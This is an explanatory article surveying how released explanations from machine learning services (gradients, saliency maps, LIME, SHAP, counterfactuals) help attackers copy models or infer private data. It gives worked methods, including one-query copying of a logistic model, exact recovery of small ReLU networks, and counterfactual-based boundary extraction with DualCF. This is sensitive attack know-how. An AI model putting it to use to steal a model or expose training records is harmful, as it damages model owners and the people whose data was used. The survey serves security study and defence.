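# How releasing explanations of an AI system's decisions can help attackers

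## What is an explanation, and how can releasing one help an attacker?

An explanation is any output, beyond the decision itself, that shows a recipient why a machine learning model made that decision. The research field that tries to produce explanations is called explainable artificial intelligence (XAI). Doctors use explanations to judge whether to trust a diagnosis, and developers use them to find faults. *A Survey of Privacy-Preserving Model Explanations* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2024) lists Google, Microsoft and IBM among the companies that have built explanation tools into their machine learning services.

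An explanation also reveals information about the model, and sometimes about people whose data the model has handled. Anyone who can use the service can collect that information, including an attacker who wants to copy the model or cause it to make mistakes. Research on this problem has grown quickly. In *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025) found 57 articles from 2019 to 2024 on the privacy risks alone.

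### One loan refusal, with and without an explanation

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a lender that turns down an applicant with an income of £30,000 and would have said yes at £45,000. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lender looks only at income and existing debt, both in thousands of pounds, and computes

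$$\text{score} = 2 \times \text{income} - 3 \times \text{debt} - 60$$

The lender approves a loan when the score is zero or higher. The applicant earns £30,000 and owes £10,000, which gives a score of −30, so the lender refuses.

If the lender gives no explanation, the applicant learns only that the application was refused. An attacker who submitted the same application would learn that the lender refuses this combination of income and debt, but not how far it was from approval or which of the two figures mattered.

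The lender might instead return a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a score for how much it influenced one decision. Suppose the average applicant earns £40,000, owes £5,000 and scores 5. Our applicant scores 35 points lower, and the attribution assigns −20 to income and −15 to debt. The applicant now knows that income lowered the score more than debt did. An attacker can also work out one of the lender's secret weights. The applicant's income was £10,000 below average and lowered the score by 20 points, so each £1,000 of income must add two points. An attacker who does not know the average can get the same weight by sending a second application with a different income and comparing the two attributions.

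A counterfactual explanation describes a nearby input for which the model would have decided differently. For example, a lender might tell a refused applicant that the loan would have been approved with an income of £45,000. This gives an attacker a point exactly on the line between refusals and approvals, even though it contains no weights. The lender might also mention that paying off the whole £10,000 debt would have changed the decision. In a model this simple, those two points are enough to draw the whole line.

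The lender's scoring rule is a model, a function that turns an input into an output. Real models contain many more adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer sets by fitting them to past examples, called training data. A query is one input sent to the model for an answer. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the decision flips, which is a straight line for the lender's rule. The gradient lists, for each feature, the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly. The lender's rule has the same gradient for every applicant, 2 for income and −3 for debt. A neural network's gradient varies from input to input, so the gradient at one input describes the model's behaviour only near that input.

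The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a system's *attack surface* as the set of points on the system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. Allana and colleagues observe that a service adds such a point when it starts returning explanations.

### What each type of explanation discloses

Explanation methods produce quite different mathematical objects, and much of what an attacker can do depends on which object is released.

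A saliency map is a feature attribution drawn as a map of the influential regions of an image or of what an agent observes. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computes one from the gradient of the model's score for a class, such as "dog", with respect to every pixel. It drops the sign of each value and, where a pixel has several colour channels, keeps only the largest value. Dropping the signs in the loan example would turn 2 and −3 into 2 and 3, so the map discloses somewhat less than the raw gradient. The map still helps an attacker because, on the paper's interpretation, large values mark the pixels where the smallest change moves the score the most.

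LIME, the method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, discloses the weights of a small stand-in model. To explain why a classifier labelled a document as it did, LIME produces many variants of the document with some words missing, asks the classifier about each variant, and fits a simple linear model to the answers. Variants close to the original count for more. Formally, the explanation is

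$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g}\; L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the real model, $g$ a candidate stand-in, $L$ the mismatch between them weighted by closeness $\pi_x$ to the input $x$, and $\Omega$ a penalty for complexity. In practice the penalty limits the explanation to a handful of words or image patches. The stand-in need only match the model near the one input. How accurately an explanation reflects what the model does is its faithfulness, and LIME aims for faithfulness locally and nowhere else. The procedure uses nothing except answers to queries.

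SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It starts from the model's average output, when nobody knows any of the features, then reveals the features one at a time and records how far the expected output shifts at each step. Because the order of revealing can matter, SHAP averages over all orders. The contributions, added to the starting average, equal the model's output exactly. For a linear model with independent features the contribution of feature $i$ reduces to

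$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \mathrm{E}[x_i])$$

that is, the feature's weight times its distance from the average, which is how the −20 and −15 came about. The formula contains the model's weight and also the applicant's own income. Someone who saw only the −20, and already knew the weight of 2 and the average of 40, could work out that the applicant earns £30,000.

A counterfactual discloses an input on or just across the decision boundary. Wachter and colleagues search for it by solving

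$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here $x'$ is the altered input, $y'$ is the wanted output and $d$ is the distance between the altered input and the original. The search raises $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to $y'$. The preferred distance divides the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies, then adds up the results. Using this distance tends to leave most features unchanged.

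They also noticed that researchers who attack image classifiers were already solving this problem, and they called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed so that a deployed model decides wrongly. Attackers usually make one by looking for the smallest change that flips the decision. The main difference is that image attacks usually spread tiny changes over many pixels and produce something that is not quite a natural image, whereas an explanation should alter a few features and describe a situation that could really occur.

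Reinforcement learning needs a different kind of explanation, because an agent makes a long series of choices and people want to know how it acts overall. The agent follows a policy, the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. A policy summary is a short selection or abstraction of its behaviour. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, ranked states by importance, defined as

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

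where $Q(s,a)$ is the reward the agent can expect in future if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. A driver choosing between two city streets that lead to the same place faces a small gap. A driver about to miss a motorway exit faces a large one. For an agent playing a version of Pac-Man, their algorithm went through 50 simulated games and kept five clips of 40 steps around the most important states. People who watched these clips were better at choosing the stronger of two agents than people who watched clips picked at random.

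States where the choice of action strongly affects the final reward are called critical states. A set of them can serve as a policy summary on its own, according to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The recipient gets a list of the situations where a mistake would most reduce the agent's reward, along with the agent's action in each.

### What attackers want

Companies had reasons to withhold explanations well before anyone measured the risk. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues listed trade secrets, other people's privacy, and the chance that customers would game the system. They proposed counterfactuals partly to address these concerns, since a counterfactual contains only the minimum needed to change a decision. This limits what one honest applicant learns, but someone who sends a thousand applications could learn much more. They also recommend giving each person several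 different counterfactuals, which would reveal more still.

The three worries correspond to attacks that now have standard names. Model extraction means building a working copy of a hidden model by querying it. The usual measure of the copy is agreement, the share of inputs on which it and the target make the same decision. (Many papers call this fidelity, but others use that word for the faithfulness of explanations.) An evasion attack changes an input so that a deployed model makes a wrong decision. Attacks on private information take two main forms, membership inference and model inversion. Membership inference works out whether a given record was in the training data, which can itself be damaging if the data came from a cancer clinic, for example. Model inversion reconstructs a private record, or one hidden attribute of it, from the model's outputs.

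In reinforcement learning, attackers can also try to disrupt an agent. An attacker who can interfere only occasionally, for instance by corrupting the agent's camera input, has to decide what to corrupt and when.

NIST's taxonomy of attacks (2025) lists model extraction under privacy, although the victim is normally the model's owner. The grouping makes some sense, because an attacker with a copy of the model can use it to prepare attacks on the people in the training data. In *A View on Vulnerabilites*, Pachl, Langer and colleagues separate attacks that exploit explanations from attacks that falsify them. For example, an attacker could falsify an explanation by altering a medical scan so that the software highlights the wrong region while its diagnosis stays the same.

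### Five ways of obtaining an explanation

*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) provides the most careful framework for comparing these attacks. Its title stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey common in security research. It examines 25 studies of attacks that actually use an explanation: 13 on model extraction, nine on membership inference and four on inversion, with one study counted twice. It leaves out evasion and the falsifying of explanations, and none of its three categories covers attacks that disrupt agents. Its literature search ended on 2 August 2026, before *XposedMIA* (2026), a membership inference attack, appeared in November.

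They sort the attacks by how the attacker gets the explanation. Most of the studies assume that the target releases it, returning an explanation along with its answer to the attacker's query, as the lender did.

Attackers can also derive explanations themselves. Anyone who can query the lender's model can run LIME on it, or train a copy and explain the copy. Attackers can still do this after the lender stops releasing its own explanations.

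An attacker may also get an explanation that leaked from another user. For example, a lender writes a report for a customer, the customer posts it online or a thief takes it from a database, and the attacker uses it to reconstruct that customer's finances. Oksuz and colleagues point out that discussions of risk often don't distinguish between the person who made the query, the person whose record the explanation concerns, and the attacker. These may be the same person or three different people.

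Privileged access is a much stronger assumption. An engineer or auditor may see quantities that are never released, such as how strongly each training record influenced the model. We can infer little about the danger of a public service from an attack that needs these quantities.

The last path is a published explanation of the whole model. For example, a lender might release a short decision tree that imitates its full model, as a gesture of transparency. Anyone can then study the tree without querying the model, and the lender cannot take it back.

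Papers on these attacks usually label the attacker's position "white-box" if the attacker knows the model's parameters and "black-box" if not. Oksuz and colleagues object that the black-box label covers very different situations. The service might return only a yes or no, a yes or no with a counterfactual, or the full gradient, and the parameters stay hidden in all three cases. A yes or no about an image of 28 by 28 pixels carries one bit of information, while the gradient for the same image is a list of 784 numbers. They propose stating separately what the attacker knows about the model and what the service returns, along with the attacker's goal, how the explanation reaches the attacker, any other data the attacker holds, and the number of queries allowed.

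### Six uses of an explanation in an attack

Oksuz and colleagues also sort attacks by the job the explanation does, and find six:

- As a gradient oracle, it supplies derivatives from which the attacker can calculate the model's parameters or train a copy faster.
- In boundary localisation, it shows where the decision flips. Counterfactuals do this directly.
- In query guidance, it tells the attacker which features are worth varying in the next query.
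- In surrogate supervision, the attacker trains a copy to reproduce the target's explanations as well as its decisions.
- As a membership statistic, it yields a number that tends to differ between records the model trained on and records it did not, such as the spread of the attribution scores or the distance to the counterfactual.
- As an inverse representation, it lets the attacker work backwards to the input, as with the −20 and the applicant's income.

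A single explanation method can help an attacker in several of these ways. A counterfactual can help someone copying the model locate its decision boundary, and its distance from the original input can help someone test whether that input was in the training data. This is a good reason to distrust any ranking of explanation methods from safe to dangerous, and Oksuz and colleagues decline to produce one. But the list of six reflects the studies it was drawn from, and it has no obvious place for a summary of critical states, which an attacker could use to decide when to act.

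### Marginal leakage

An attack that uses explanations and succeeds has not thereby shown that the explanations were to blame. The attacker might have done nearly as well from the decisions alone. The quantity that matters to someone deciding whether to release explanations is marginal leakage, which Oksuz and colleagues write as

$$\Delta_{\text{XAI}} = M(A \mid o, e, K, Q) - M(A \mid o, K, Q)$$

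$M$ is a measure of success for the attack $A$, $o$ is the model's ordinary output, $e$ is the explanation, $K$ is whatever else the attacker knows, and $Q$ is the number of queries allowed. Everything except $e$ must be the same on both sides. If $M$ measures error, so that lower is better for the attacker, the sign reverses.

In an invented example, an attacker sends 1,000 queries to the lender, trains a copy on the decisions and attributions, and reaches 91% agreement. With the same queries and training method but no attributions, the attacker reaches 84%, so the marginal leakage is 7 percentage points. If the paper reporting the attack compares it with an older method that reached 70%, it will show a 21-point improvement. A reader could easily credit the explanations with all of that improvement, although 14 of the points came from a better attack method.

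Keeping $Q$ the same is difficult because queries can be counted in more than one way. Ribeiro and colleagues timed LIME with 5,000 samples for each explanation. An attacker who requests one such explanation sends a single query and receives a summary of 5,000 evaluations of the model. If $Q$ counts requests, the explanation looks extremely valuable. If $Q$ counts evaluations, and the attacker could have sent 5,000 queries and run LIME independently, the advantage may shrink to almost nothing. Either count is valid, but researchers have to state which one they use.

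Few studies make this comparison cleanly. Many add explanations to an attack and also change the optimiser, the way queries are chosen or the model architecture, so their results show how strong the whole attack is but not how much the explanations contributed.

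## How can gradients and saliency maps be used to copy a model?

The gradient of the lender's score is the list of weights, so releasing the gradient would reveal the weights. Many services do more with the score than compare it to zero. Logistic regression, for example, converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1, but one query is still enough to copy the model.

### Copying a logistic model with one query

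Suppose a service scores two features with secret weights 2 and −1, and adds a secret constant of 0.5, called the bias:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = 2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5$$

An attacker sends the input (1, 1). The score $z$ is 1.5, so the service answers with a probability of about 0.818. As its explanation it returns the gradient of that probability. By the chain rule, this gradient equals the weights multiplied by $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.149 here:

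$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,(2,\,-1) \approx (0.298,\,-0.149)$$

The attacker knows $p$, so they can divide the gradient by 0.149 to get the weights (2, −1). To find the bias, the attacker turns the probability back into a score by taking the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 1.5. At this input the weights contribute 2 − 1 = 1 to the score, so the bias is the remaining 0.5. The copy now agrees with the target on every input.

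Without the gradient, the attacker could get the same copy with three queries, because each probability gives one equation and there are three unknowns. The explanation saved two queries. The saving grows with the number of features. For a model of this kind that takes a 28 by 28 pixel image as input, the gradient cuts the number of queries from 785 to one.

A saliency map that drops the signs would show (0.298, 0.149), so the attacker would learn that the weights are 2 and 1 but not which are negative. A second query at (2, 2) reveals the signs. The log-odds there are 2.5, one higher than at the first query, and only weights of +2 and −1 produce that rise. With hundreds of features, finding the signs would take more queries, because the service returns each probability to a limited number of digits.

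### Recovering a small neural network exactly

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, showed that gradients can also give away a whole neural network, provided it is small enough and has the right structure. Their target has $d$ inputs and one layer of $h$ hidden units:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i \max(A_i \cdot x,\; 0)$$

Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, $A_i \cdot x$. If the sum is positive, the unit passes it on, multiplied by $w_i$. Otherwise it contributes nothing. This on-off rule is called a ReLU (rectified linear unit). The inputs where the sum is zero form a flat surface, or hyperplane, and the unit is on for inputs on one side of it and off for inputs on the other.

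The units' hyperplanes divide the input space into regions. Inside a region the same units stay on, so the network behaves like a linear model with a constant gradient, equal to the sum of $w_i A_i$ over those units. If the input crosses one hyperplane, one unit switches and the gradient jumps by that unit's $w_i A_i$.

The network $f(x) = 3\max(x_1, 0) - 2\max(x_2, 0)$ has two units. At (−1, 1), only the second unit is on, and the gradient is (0, −2). At (1, 1), both are on, and the gradient is (3, −2). Subtracting the first gradient from the second leaves (3, 0), which is the first unit's contribution.

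The attacker looks for these jumps along a random straight line, which almost certainly crosses every hyperplane. The attacker requests the gradient at both ends and the midpoint of a long stretch of the line. If the gradients at the left end and the midpoint differ, the left half contains a jump, and the attacker searches there. Otherwise the attacker searches the right half. The attacker keeps halving until the stretch is so short that it very probably contains a single jump, then subtracts the gradient at one end from the gradient at the other. The search resumes just past that jump, and after $h$ rounds the attacker has every hidden unit.

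A jump of (3, 0) is still ambiguous, because it could come from the unit $3\max(x_1, 0)$ switching on or from the unit $3\max(-x_1, 0)$ switching off. To decide between them, the attacker picks $h$ points inside one region, asks for the network's output at those points and at their mirror images through the origin, and solves the resulting $2h$ linear equations.

Milli and colleagues proved that this works with high probability after $O(h \log h)$ queries, which grows slightly faster than the number of hidden units $h$. The bound doesn't depend on the number of inputs $d$. No attack could do much better, since the network has $dh + h$ parameters and each query returns only about $d$ numbers.

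If the service returns the output and no gradient, any attack needs on the order of $dh$ queries. Papers often call these label queries, but in this proof each one returns the network's numerical output, not just a class label. The same algorithm still works without released gradients, because the attacker can estimate each gradient with about $d$ queries by changing each input slightly in turn and recording how the output changes. Releasing the gradient as an explanation therefore reduces the number of queries needed to copy the model by a factor of roughly $d$.

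The proof depends on several conditions that a real service may not meet. The vectors $A_i$ must be linearly independent, which rules out any network with more hidden units than inputs. The proof also assumes that the hidden units have no bias terms, that the attacker knows how many hidden units there are, and that the service returns exact gradients.

*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) later proved that outputs alone are often enough to identify the structure and weights of deeper networks. An algorithm in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (2021) rebuilds each gradient it needs from $d$ queries. Withholding gradients therefore forces attackers to make more queries but doesn't stop these attacks. Withholding the numerical scores as well, and releasing only class labels, would do more, because a tiny change to an input almost never changes the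 label.

Attackers can also use a coarser gradient, which they can estimate without any explanation from the service. *Fully Exploiting Every Real Sample* (2024) describes an attack that divides an image into patches of similar pixels, changes one patch at a time and watches the output. An image has far fewer patches than pixels, so this takes far fewer queries than changing each pixel separately. Changes to whole patches also look less like adversarial examples, which some services try to detect.

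### Training a copy to match gradients

The exact method doesn't extend to the networks that people were using even in 2018, so Milli and colleagues also tried something simpler. An attacker without explanations would send inputs to the target and train a new network to give the same outputs. They added a second training goal, that the copy's gradients should match the target's as well. The copy $\hat f$ minimises

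$$\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla \hat f(x)\|^2 + \lambda\, \ell(f(x), \hat f(x))$$

where $\ell$ measures the mismatch in outputs and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

They tested this on two standard sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of ten kinds of object). In the main experiments, the attacker had up to 10,000 unlabelled images of the right kind and used the same type of network as the target. They measured the copy's accuracy on 10,000 further images rather than its agreement with the target.

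For a small convolutional network (the usual design for images) on MNIST, the copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 output-only queries. The reduction was also a hundredfold on CIFAR-10, where the same design took 100 gradient queries instead of 10,000 output-only queries.

Gradients reduced the number of queries less for larger target models. Copying a one-layer network on MNIST took about a thousand times fewer queries with gradients. For VGG11 and ResNet-18, two larger networks tested on CIFAR-10, reaching 75% accuracy took only ten times fewer. When the attacker guessed the architecture wrongly and tried to copy VGG11 with a ResNet-18, gradients helped very little.

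This comparison isolates the extra leakage from gradients fairly well, since the two attacks differ only in whether the copy also trains on them. But counting queries overstates the gradients' advantage, because each gradient contains far more numbers than an ordinary response. Ten gradients, each for a 784-pixel image, contain at least 7,840 numbers, while 1,000 ordinary queries on ten digit classes return 10,000 probabilities. The hundredfold saving in queries should still worry an operator who limits requests, but it doesn't mean the attacker learns a hundred times more from each number.

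Gradients helped most when the attacker had no suitable images. Milli and colleagues sent random noise to the MNIST convolutional network and got a copy with 84% accuracy from 10 gradient queries. With outputs alone, 10,000 noise queries produced a copy with 71% accuracy.

### Copying without any real data

Random noise makes inefficient queries, so a family of attacks called data-free model extraction trains a second network, the generator, to produce better ones. The generator turns random numbers into images, which don't need to look like anything recognizable. The attacker sends these images to the target and trains the copy on the target's outputs. The attacker alternates this with training the generator to produce images on which the copy and the target disagree, because the copy learns most from those.

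To train the generator, the attacker has to know how changing each pixel would change the disagreement $L$. Writing $\ell$ for the function that compares the two outputs, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x L = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat f}\,\nabla_x \hat f(x) + \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f}\,\nabla_x f(x)$$

The attacker owns the copy $\hat f$ and can compute everything in this formula except $\nabla_x f(x)$, the target's gradient. Earlier attacks estimated this gradient by sending extra queries with slightly altered images. *MEGEX* (2021) introduced an attack that takes it directly from the explanation. If the service returns raw gradients, the generator trains exactly as it would if the attacker had the target's parameters.

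The experiment on CIFAR-10 compared this attack with DFME, an earlier data-free attack, using closely matched networks and training settings. Oksuz and colleagues report that DFME's copy reached 81.13% accuracy after 20 million queries. The copy trained with gradients reached that accuracy after 2.5 million queries, and 91.61% by 20 million. At ten queries a second, 2.5 million queries take about three days and 20 million take about 23. The eightfold reduction is useful to an attacker, but either number of queries would be hard to hide from an attentive operator.

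Services often process gradients before showing them, because raw gradients produce noisy images. Miura, Shibahara and Yanai (2022), in a follow-up also titled *MEGEX*, tested whether two common kinds of processing make the attack harder.

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image several times and averages the gradients. On CIFAR-10, copies made with SmoothGrad explanations reached only about 40% accuracy when the service averaged one or ten noisy versions, and about 60% when it averaged 25, compared with 95.54% for the target model. Gradients at noisy versions of an image differ from the gradient at the image itself, which the generator apparently needs quite precisely.

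Both results are worse than the 81% that DFME reached without explanations, so an attacker who used SmoothGrad this way would have done better to ignore it. The protection from smoothing is also limited, because the attacker can go back to DFME and make 20 million queries.

The second method, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one, then multiplies each pixel's total by the pixel's value. An attacker can try to undo this by requesting two explanations, one of the image and one of a very slightly brighter version. The two paths differ only at the very end, so the difference between the explanations should reveal the gradient at the image itself. On CIFAR-10, this produced a copy with only about 40% accuracy. Miura and colleagues suggest this is because a deep network's linear regions are so small that even a slight brightening moves the image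 into another one.

Rounding might be part of the problem too. The experiment brightened the image by one part in 100 million, a change too small for the 32-bit numbers that most deep learning software uses by default to represent. If the experiment used those numbers, rounding would have destroyed the signal.

The processing mattered less on easier tasks. SmoothGrad explanations were about as useful as raw gradients on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. On SVHN, a set of house-number pictures, every variant produced a good copy, including one whose generator never learned anything. Random images were already enough there, so explanations can't have added much.

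Milli and colleagues found almost no difference between SmoothGrad and raw gradients, which seems to contradict the CIFAR-10 result. Their attacker had real images and used the gradients only as extra training data for the copy. In MEGEX, the gradients guide the search for queries, so errors in them probably harm the attack more. An operator who has tested a smoothed explanation against one of these attacks therefore can't assume it will protect against the other.

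### Matching explanations as well as decisions

A copy can learn from explanations that aren't gradients at all. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes a general objective with two parts, which amounts to choosing the copy $M'$ that minimises

$$L(M'(x), M(x)) + \lambda\, D(E_{M'}(x), E_M(x))$$

Here $M$ is the target, $E$ is the explanation of each model's decision, $L$ measures how much the two models' decisions differ, and $D$ measures how much their explanations differ. Matching gradients is the special case where $E$ is the gradient. Two models can give the same answer for different reasons, so a copy that also matches the target's reasons should do better on new inputs.

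Yan and colleagues built three attacks on this principle. In one, the copy learns to predict the target's decision and reproduce its saliency map at the same time. Oksuz and colleagues single out this attack because it allows a fair comparison of training with and without explanations within the same design. Adding explanations raised the copy's accuracy by up to 1.25 percentage points on MNIST, 1.53 on Fashion-MNIST, 9.25 on CIFAR-10 and 7.45 on CIFAR-100. The gains on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST were probably small because a copy trained on decisions alone already does well on them.

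*Explanation-based data-free model extraction attacks* describes another attack by the same group, which needs no real images and uses the mismatch in explanations to guide the generator. It worked with LIME and with Grad-CAM, which marks broad regions of an image rather than single pixels. The copies were more accurate than those of two earlier data-free attacks. Adding simple noise to the explanations changed the copies' accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points, so either the attack tolerates noise or it was getting little from the explanations.

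The third attack can also be used against models that come without explanations, and Allana and colleagues list it as an example of using explanation methods against such models. The attacker derives explanations from the target's answers and trains the copy on them. According to Oksuz and colleagues, this gave the attacker part of the advantage that released explanations give.

The most detailed recent test is in *How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2025), which studied graph neural networks that predict properties of molecules. These models take a network of connected items as input, in this case atoms joined by chemical bonds. A drug company might offer such a model as an online service. The model's explanation of a prediction is an importance score for each atom.

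Their attack, EGSteal, ignores the size of the scores, because different explanation methods use very different scales. It looks only at the order. For each pair of atoms where the target ranks atom $i$ above atom $j$, the copy pays a penalty of

$$-\log \sigma(E'_i - E'_j)$$

where $E'$ is the copy's own importance score and $\sigma$ is the function that turned the score into a probability in the logistic example. The penalty is small when the copy puts the two atoms in the same order as the target and grows when it reverses them.

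EGSteal also uses the explanations to make extra training examples without more queries. The attacker deletes some of the atoms that the explanation ranks as least important, or rearranges their bonds, and assumes that the target's decision stays the same. Each query therefore yields several labelled molecules, and the labels will usually be correct if the explanations are faithful.

On NCI109, a set of molecules from cancer screening, a copy trained on decisions alone agreed with the target on 74.40% of molecules. With the same number of queries, EGSteal reached 85.99%, which is 11.59 percentage points more. EfficientGNN, an earlier attack that makes extra training examples without using explanations, reached only 76.51%, so extra examples might account for only part of EGSteal's gain. An adaptation of Milli and colleagues' method reached 75.73%, which suggests that explanations help much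 more when the attacker compares rankings, as EGSteal does.

The gain depended heavily on which explanation the target released:

| Explanation method used by the target | Agreement of the copy | Gain over decisions alone |
|---|---|---|
| Graph-CAM | 85.99% | 11.59 points |
| Grad-CAM | 85.43% | 11.03 points |
| Gradient | 78.50% | 4.10 points |
| PGExplainer | 77.99% | 3.59 points |
| GNNExplainer | 77.75% | 3.35 points |

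The copy uses Graph-CAM to generate its explanations, so it can most easily match a target that uses Graph-CAM or the closely related Grad-CAM. This does not necessarily make Graph-CAM the most dangerous method to release, because an attacker who expected a different method could presumably build the copy around that one.

Ma and colleagues also attacked stronger targets that had first been trained extensively on other molecules. On a set of compounds tested against HIV, EGSteal agreed with the target on 95.54% of molecules, slightly less than the 97.56% reached by an attack without explanations. Agreement is a poor measure here because one class is so much more common that a copy could score very highly by always choosing it. The area under the ROC curve, which allows for this imbalance (50% for guessing, 100% for perfect ranking), rose from 59.71% with decisions alone to 66.00% with EGSteal.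 The target itself scored 78.94%, so the copy was still a poor substitute.

### Larger models

The extraction studies that Oksuz and colleagues reviewed all attack models of images, tables or graphs, not language models. The largest image networks they name, VGG11, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, date from the mid-2010s. Newer work has mostly moved to other kinds of data rather than to larger models. *Cutpurse* (2026), for instance, examines explanation-guided copying on tables, where an attacker can use LIME and SHAP scores to choose which features to vary next.

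Gradients explain large language models badly because nobody can change a word by a very small amount. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) notes that researchers have mostly applied gradient methods to older language models such as BERT and have had little success so far with modern ones. Operators of the largest models therefore have little reason to release gradients.

Results on smaller models hint that gradients would save an attacker fewer queries on a large one. The saving in Milli and colleagues' tests fell from a thousandfold to tenfold as the networks grew, and EGSteal gained less when its target was a graph transformer, a relative of the design behind language models. But the largest networks in those tests are tiny by current standards, and a tenfold saving would be worth a great deal to an attacker who pays for every query.

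## How much of a decision boundary do counterfactual explanations give away?

If a counterfactual is the nearest input across the decision boundary, an attacker can use it to work out which way the gradient points, even though it is only a single input. When the model is linear, the counterfactual for a single refusal can be enough to copy the whole boundary.

### Copying a loan model from one refusal

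Suppose a lender looks at two features, $u$ and $v$ (income and savings, say, in convenient units), and approves an application when

$$3u + 4v \ge 20$$

An applicant at (2, 1) scores 10, so the lender rejects the application. To explain the decision, the lender gives (3.2, 2.6), the nearest point by straight-line distance that it would have approved.

The score rises fastest in the direction of the weights, (3, 4), so the shortest route to approval runs in that direction. The two points differ by (1.2, 1.6), which is 0.4 times (3, 4), so an attacker can subtract one point from the other to get the weights in the right proportion. The second point lies on the boundary, so putting it into $3u + 4v$ gives the threshold of 20. The lender's real weights might be 30 and 40 with a threshold of 200, but every decision would be the same.

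An attacker could also find the line from decisions alone, though this takes more queries. The attacker starts with one refused point and one approved point, tests the midpoint, keeps the half in which the decision changes, and repeats. Ten queries locate the crossing point to within about a thousandth of the original distance. Two crossing points fix the line, so about 20 queries reveal as much as one counterfactual. With ten features, the attacker would need ten crossing points and about 100 queries.

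The lender might prefer simpler advice that changes only one feature. The smallest such change raises $v$ by 2.5 and leads to (2, 3.5). This point is also on the boundary, but the direction of the change now shows only that $v$ counts for at least as much per unit as $u$. A second refusal is usually enough to work out the boundary. An applicant at (0, 0) would get the answer (0, 5), and the lender's boundary is the line through (2, 3.5) and (0, 5). The attacker has to choose the second applicant with some care, because an applicant at (2, 0) would get (2, 3.5) again.

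A lender might also return a point inside the approved region, rather than on its boundary, so that the advice still works if the model changes slightly. With a margin of one unit of distance, the returned point is (3.8, 3.4), which scores 25. The direction still reveals the weights, but the threshold could be anywhere between 10 and 25. An attacker who knows the margin can step back one unit to reach the boundary. Otherwise, the attacker can use ten yes-or-no queries between the two points to narrow the threshold to a range of about 0.015.

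The attacker learns least if the lender answers with a past customer who was approved, for instance at (5, 3). That point isn't on the boundary, and it doesn't lie in the direction of the weights from the refused applicant. The attacker has only one refused example and one approved example, which many different lines could separate.

### Training a copy on counterfactuals

A neural network's boundary usually curves, so most attackers train a copy instead of solving for the weights. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) described the first such attack. The attacker sends in records, collects a decision and a counterfactual for each, and trains a network on both, treating each counterfactual as an ordinary example of the other class.

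They tested it on Adult, a set of US census records, where the target predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. With 1,000 queries, an attacker who had similar real records reached 94% to 95% agreement with the target. An attacker who knew only how common each value of each feature was reached about 93%, and one who knew neither and sent random combinations reached 84% to 86%. Knowing the target's architecture made little difference. A copy trained on 8,059 decisions without counterfactuals reached only 81%.

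That comparison probably makes counterfactuals look more valuable than they are. The copy trained on decisions alone predicted people's incomes with 76% accuracy, but about 76% of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, so a copy that answered "no" for everyone would have scored the same. On a second dataset, of credit card customers in Taiwan, the equivalent copy's accuracy was about 78%, which also matched the share of the larger class. Training may have failed in both cases. If so, the attacker who sent in random combinations did only three to five percentage points better than someone who always answered "no".

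Counterfactuals help an attacker copy a model because each query yields one example from each side of the decision boundary. Oksuz and colleagues describe a later experiment in which ordinary counterfactuals improved the copy, while counterfactuals generated with privacy protection reduced its agreement with the original model towards the level achieved without counterfactuals.

Giving each person several counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues recommend, made the attack stronger. Aïvodji and colleagues generated counterfactuals with DiCE, a tool that can offer several ways to change a decision. Agreement rose as the number of counterfactuals per query increased from three to seven, perhaps because each extra one reveals another part of the boundary. Asking for counterfactuals that were closer to the original record and more different from each other also tended to strengthen the attack.

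### Why the copied boundary shifts

Treating counterfactuals as ordinary training examples introduces a systematic error. A network trained to separate two groups tends to put its boundary about halfway between them. Suppose the attacker trains on the refused applicant at (2, 1) and the counterfactual at (3.8, 3.4). The counterfactual is closer to the true boundary than the applicant is, so the halfway point falls on the refused side. That point, (2.9, 2.2), scores 17.5, so the copy will approve people who score between 17.5 and 20, whom the lender refuses.

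In *DualCF*, Wang, Qian and Miao (2022) corrected this with a second request. The attacker submits the counterfactual as a new application and asks what would have led to a refusal. If the lender uses the same margin in both directions, the answer is (2.6, 1.8), which scores 15. The point halfway between the two counterfactuals is (3.2, 2.6), exactly on the boundary. They proved that one such pair is enough to copy any linear model.

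The proof does not cover neural networks, but the two counterfactuals still make better training examples than a counterfactual and a distant applicant. In tests on two artificial and three real datasets, DualCF reached the highest agreement when queries were scarce, and its results varied less between runs. Attacks with counterfactuals also beat attacks with decisions alone. The differences shrank as queries increased, because enough decisions produce a good copy even without counterfactuals.

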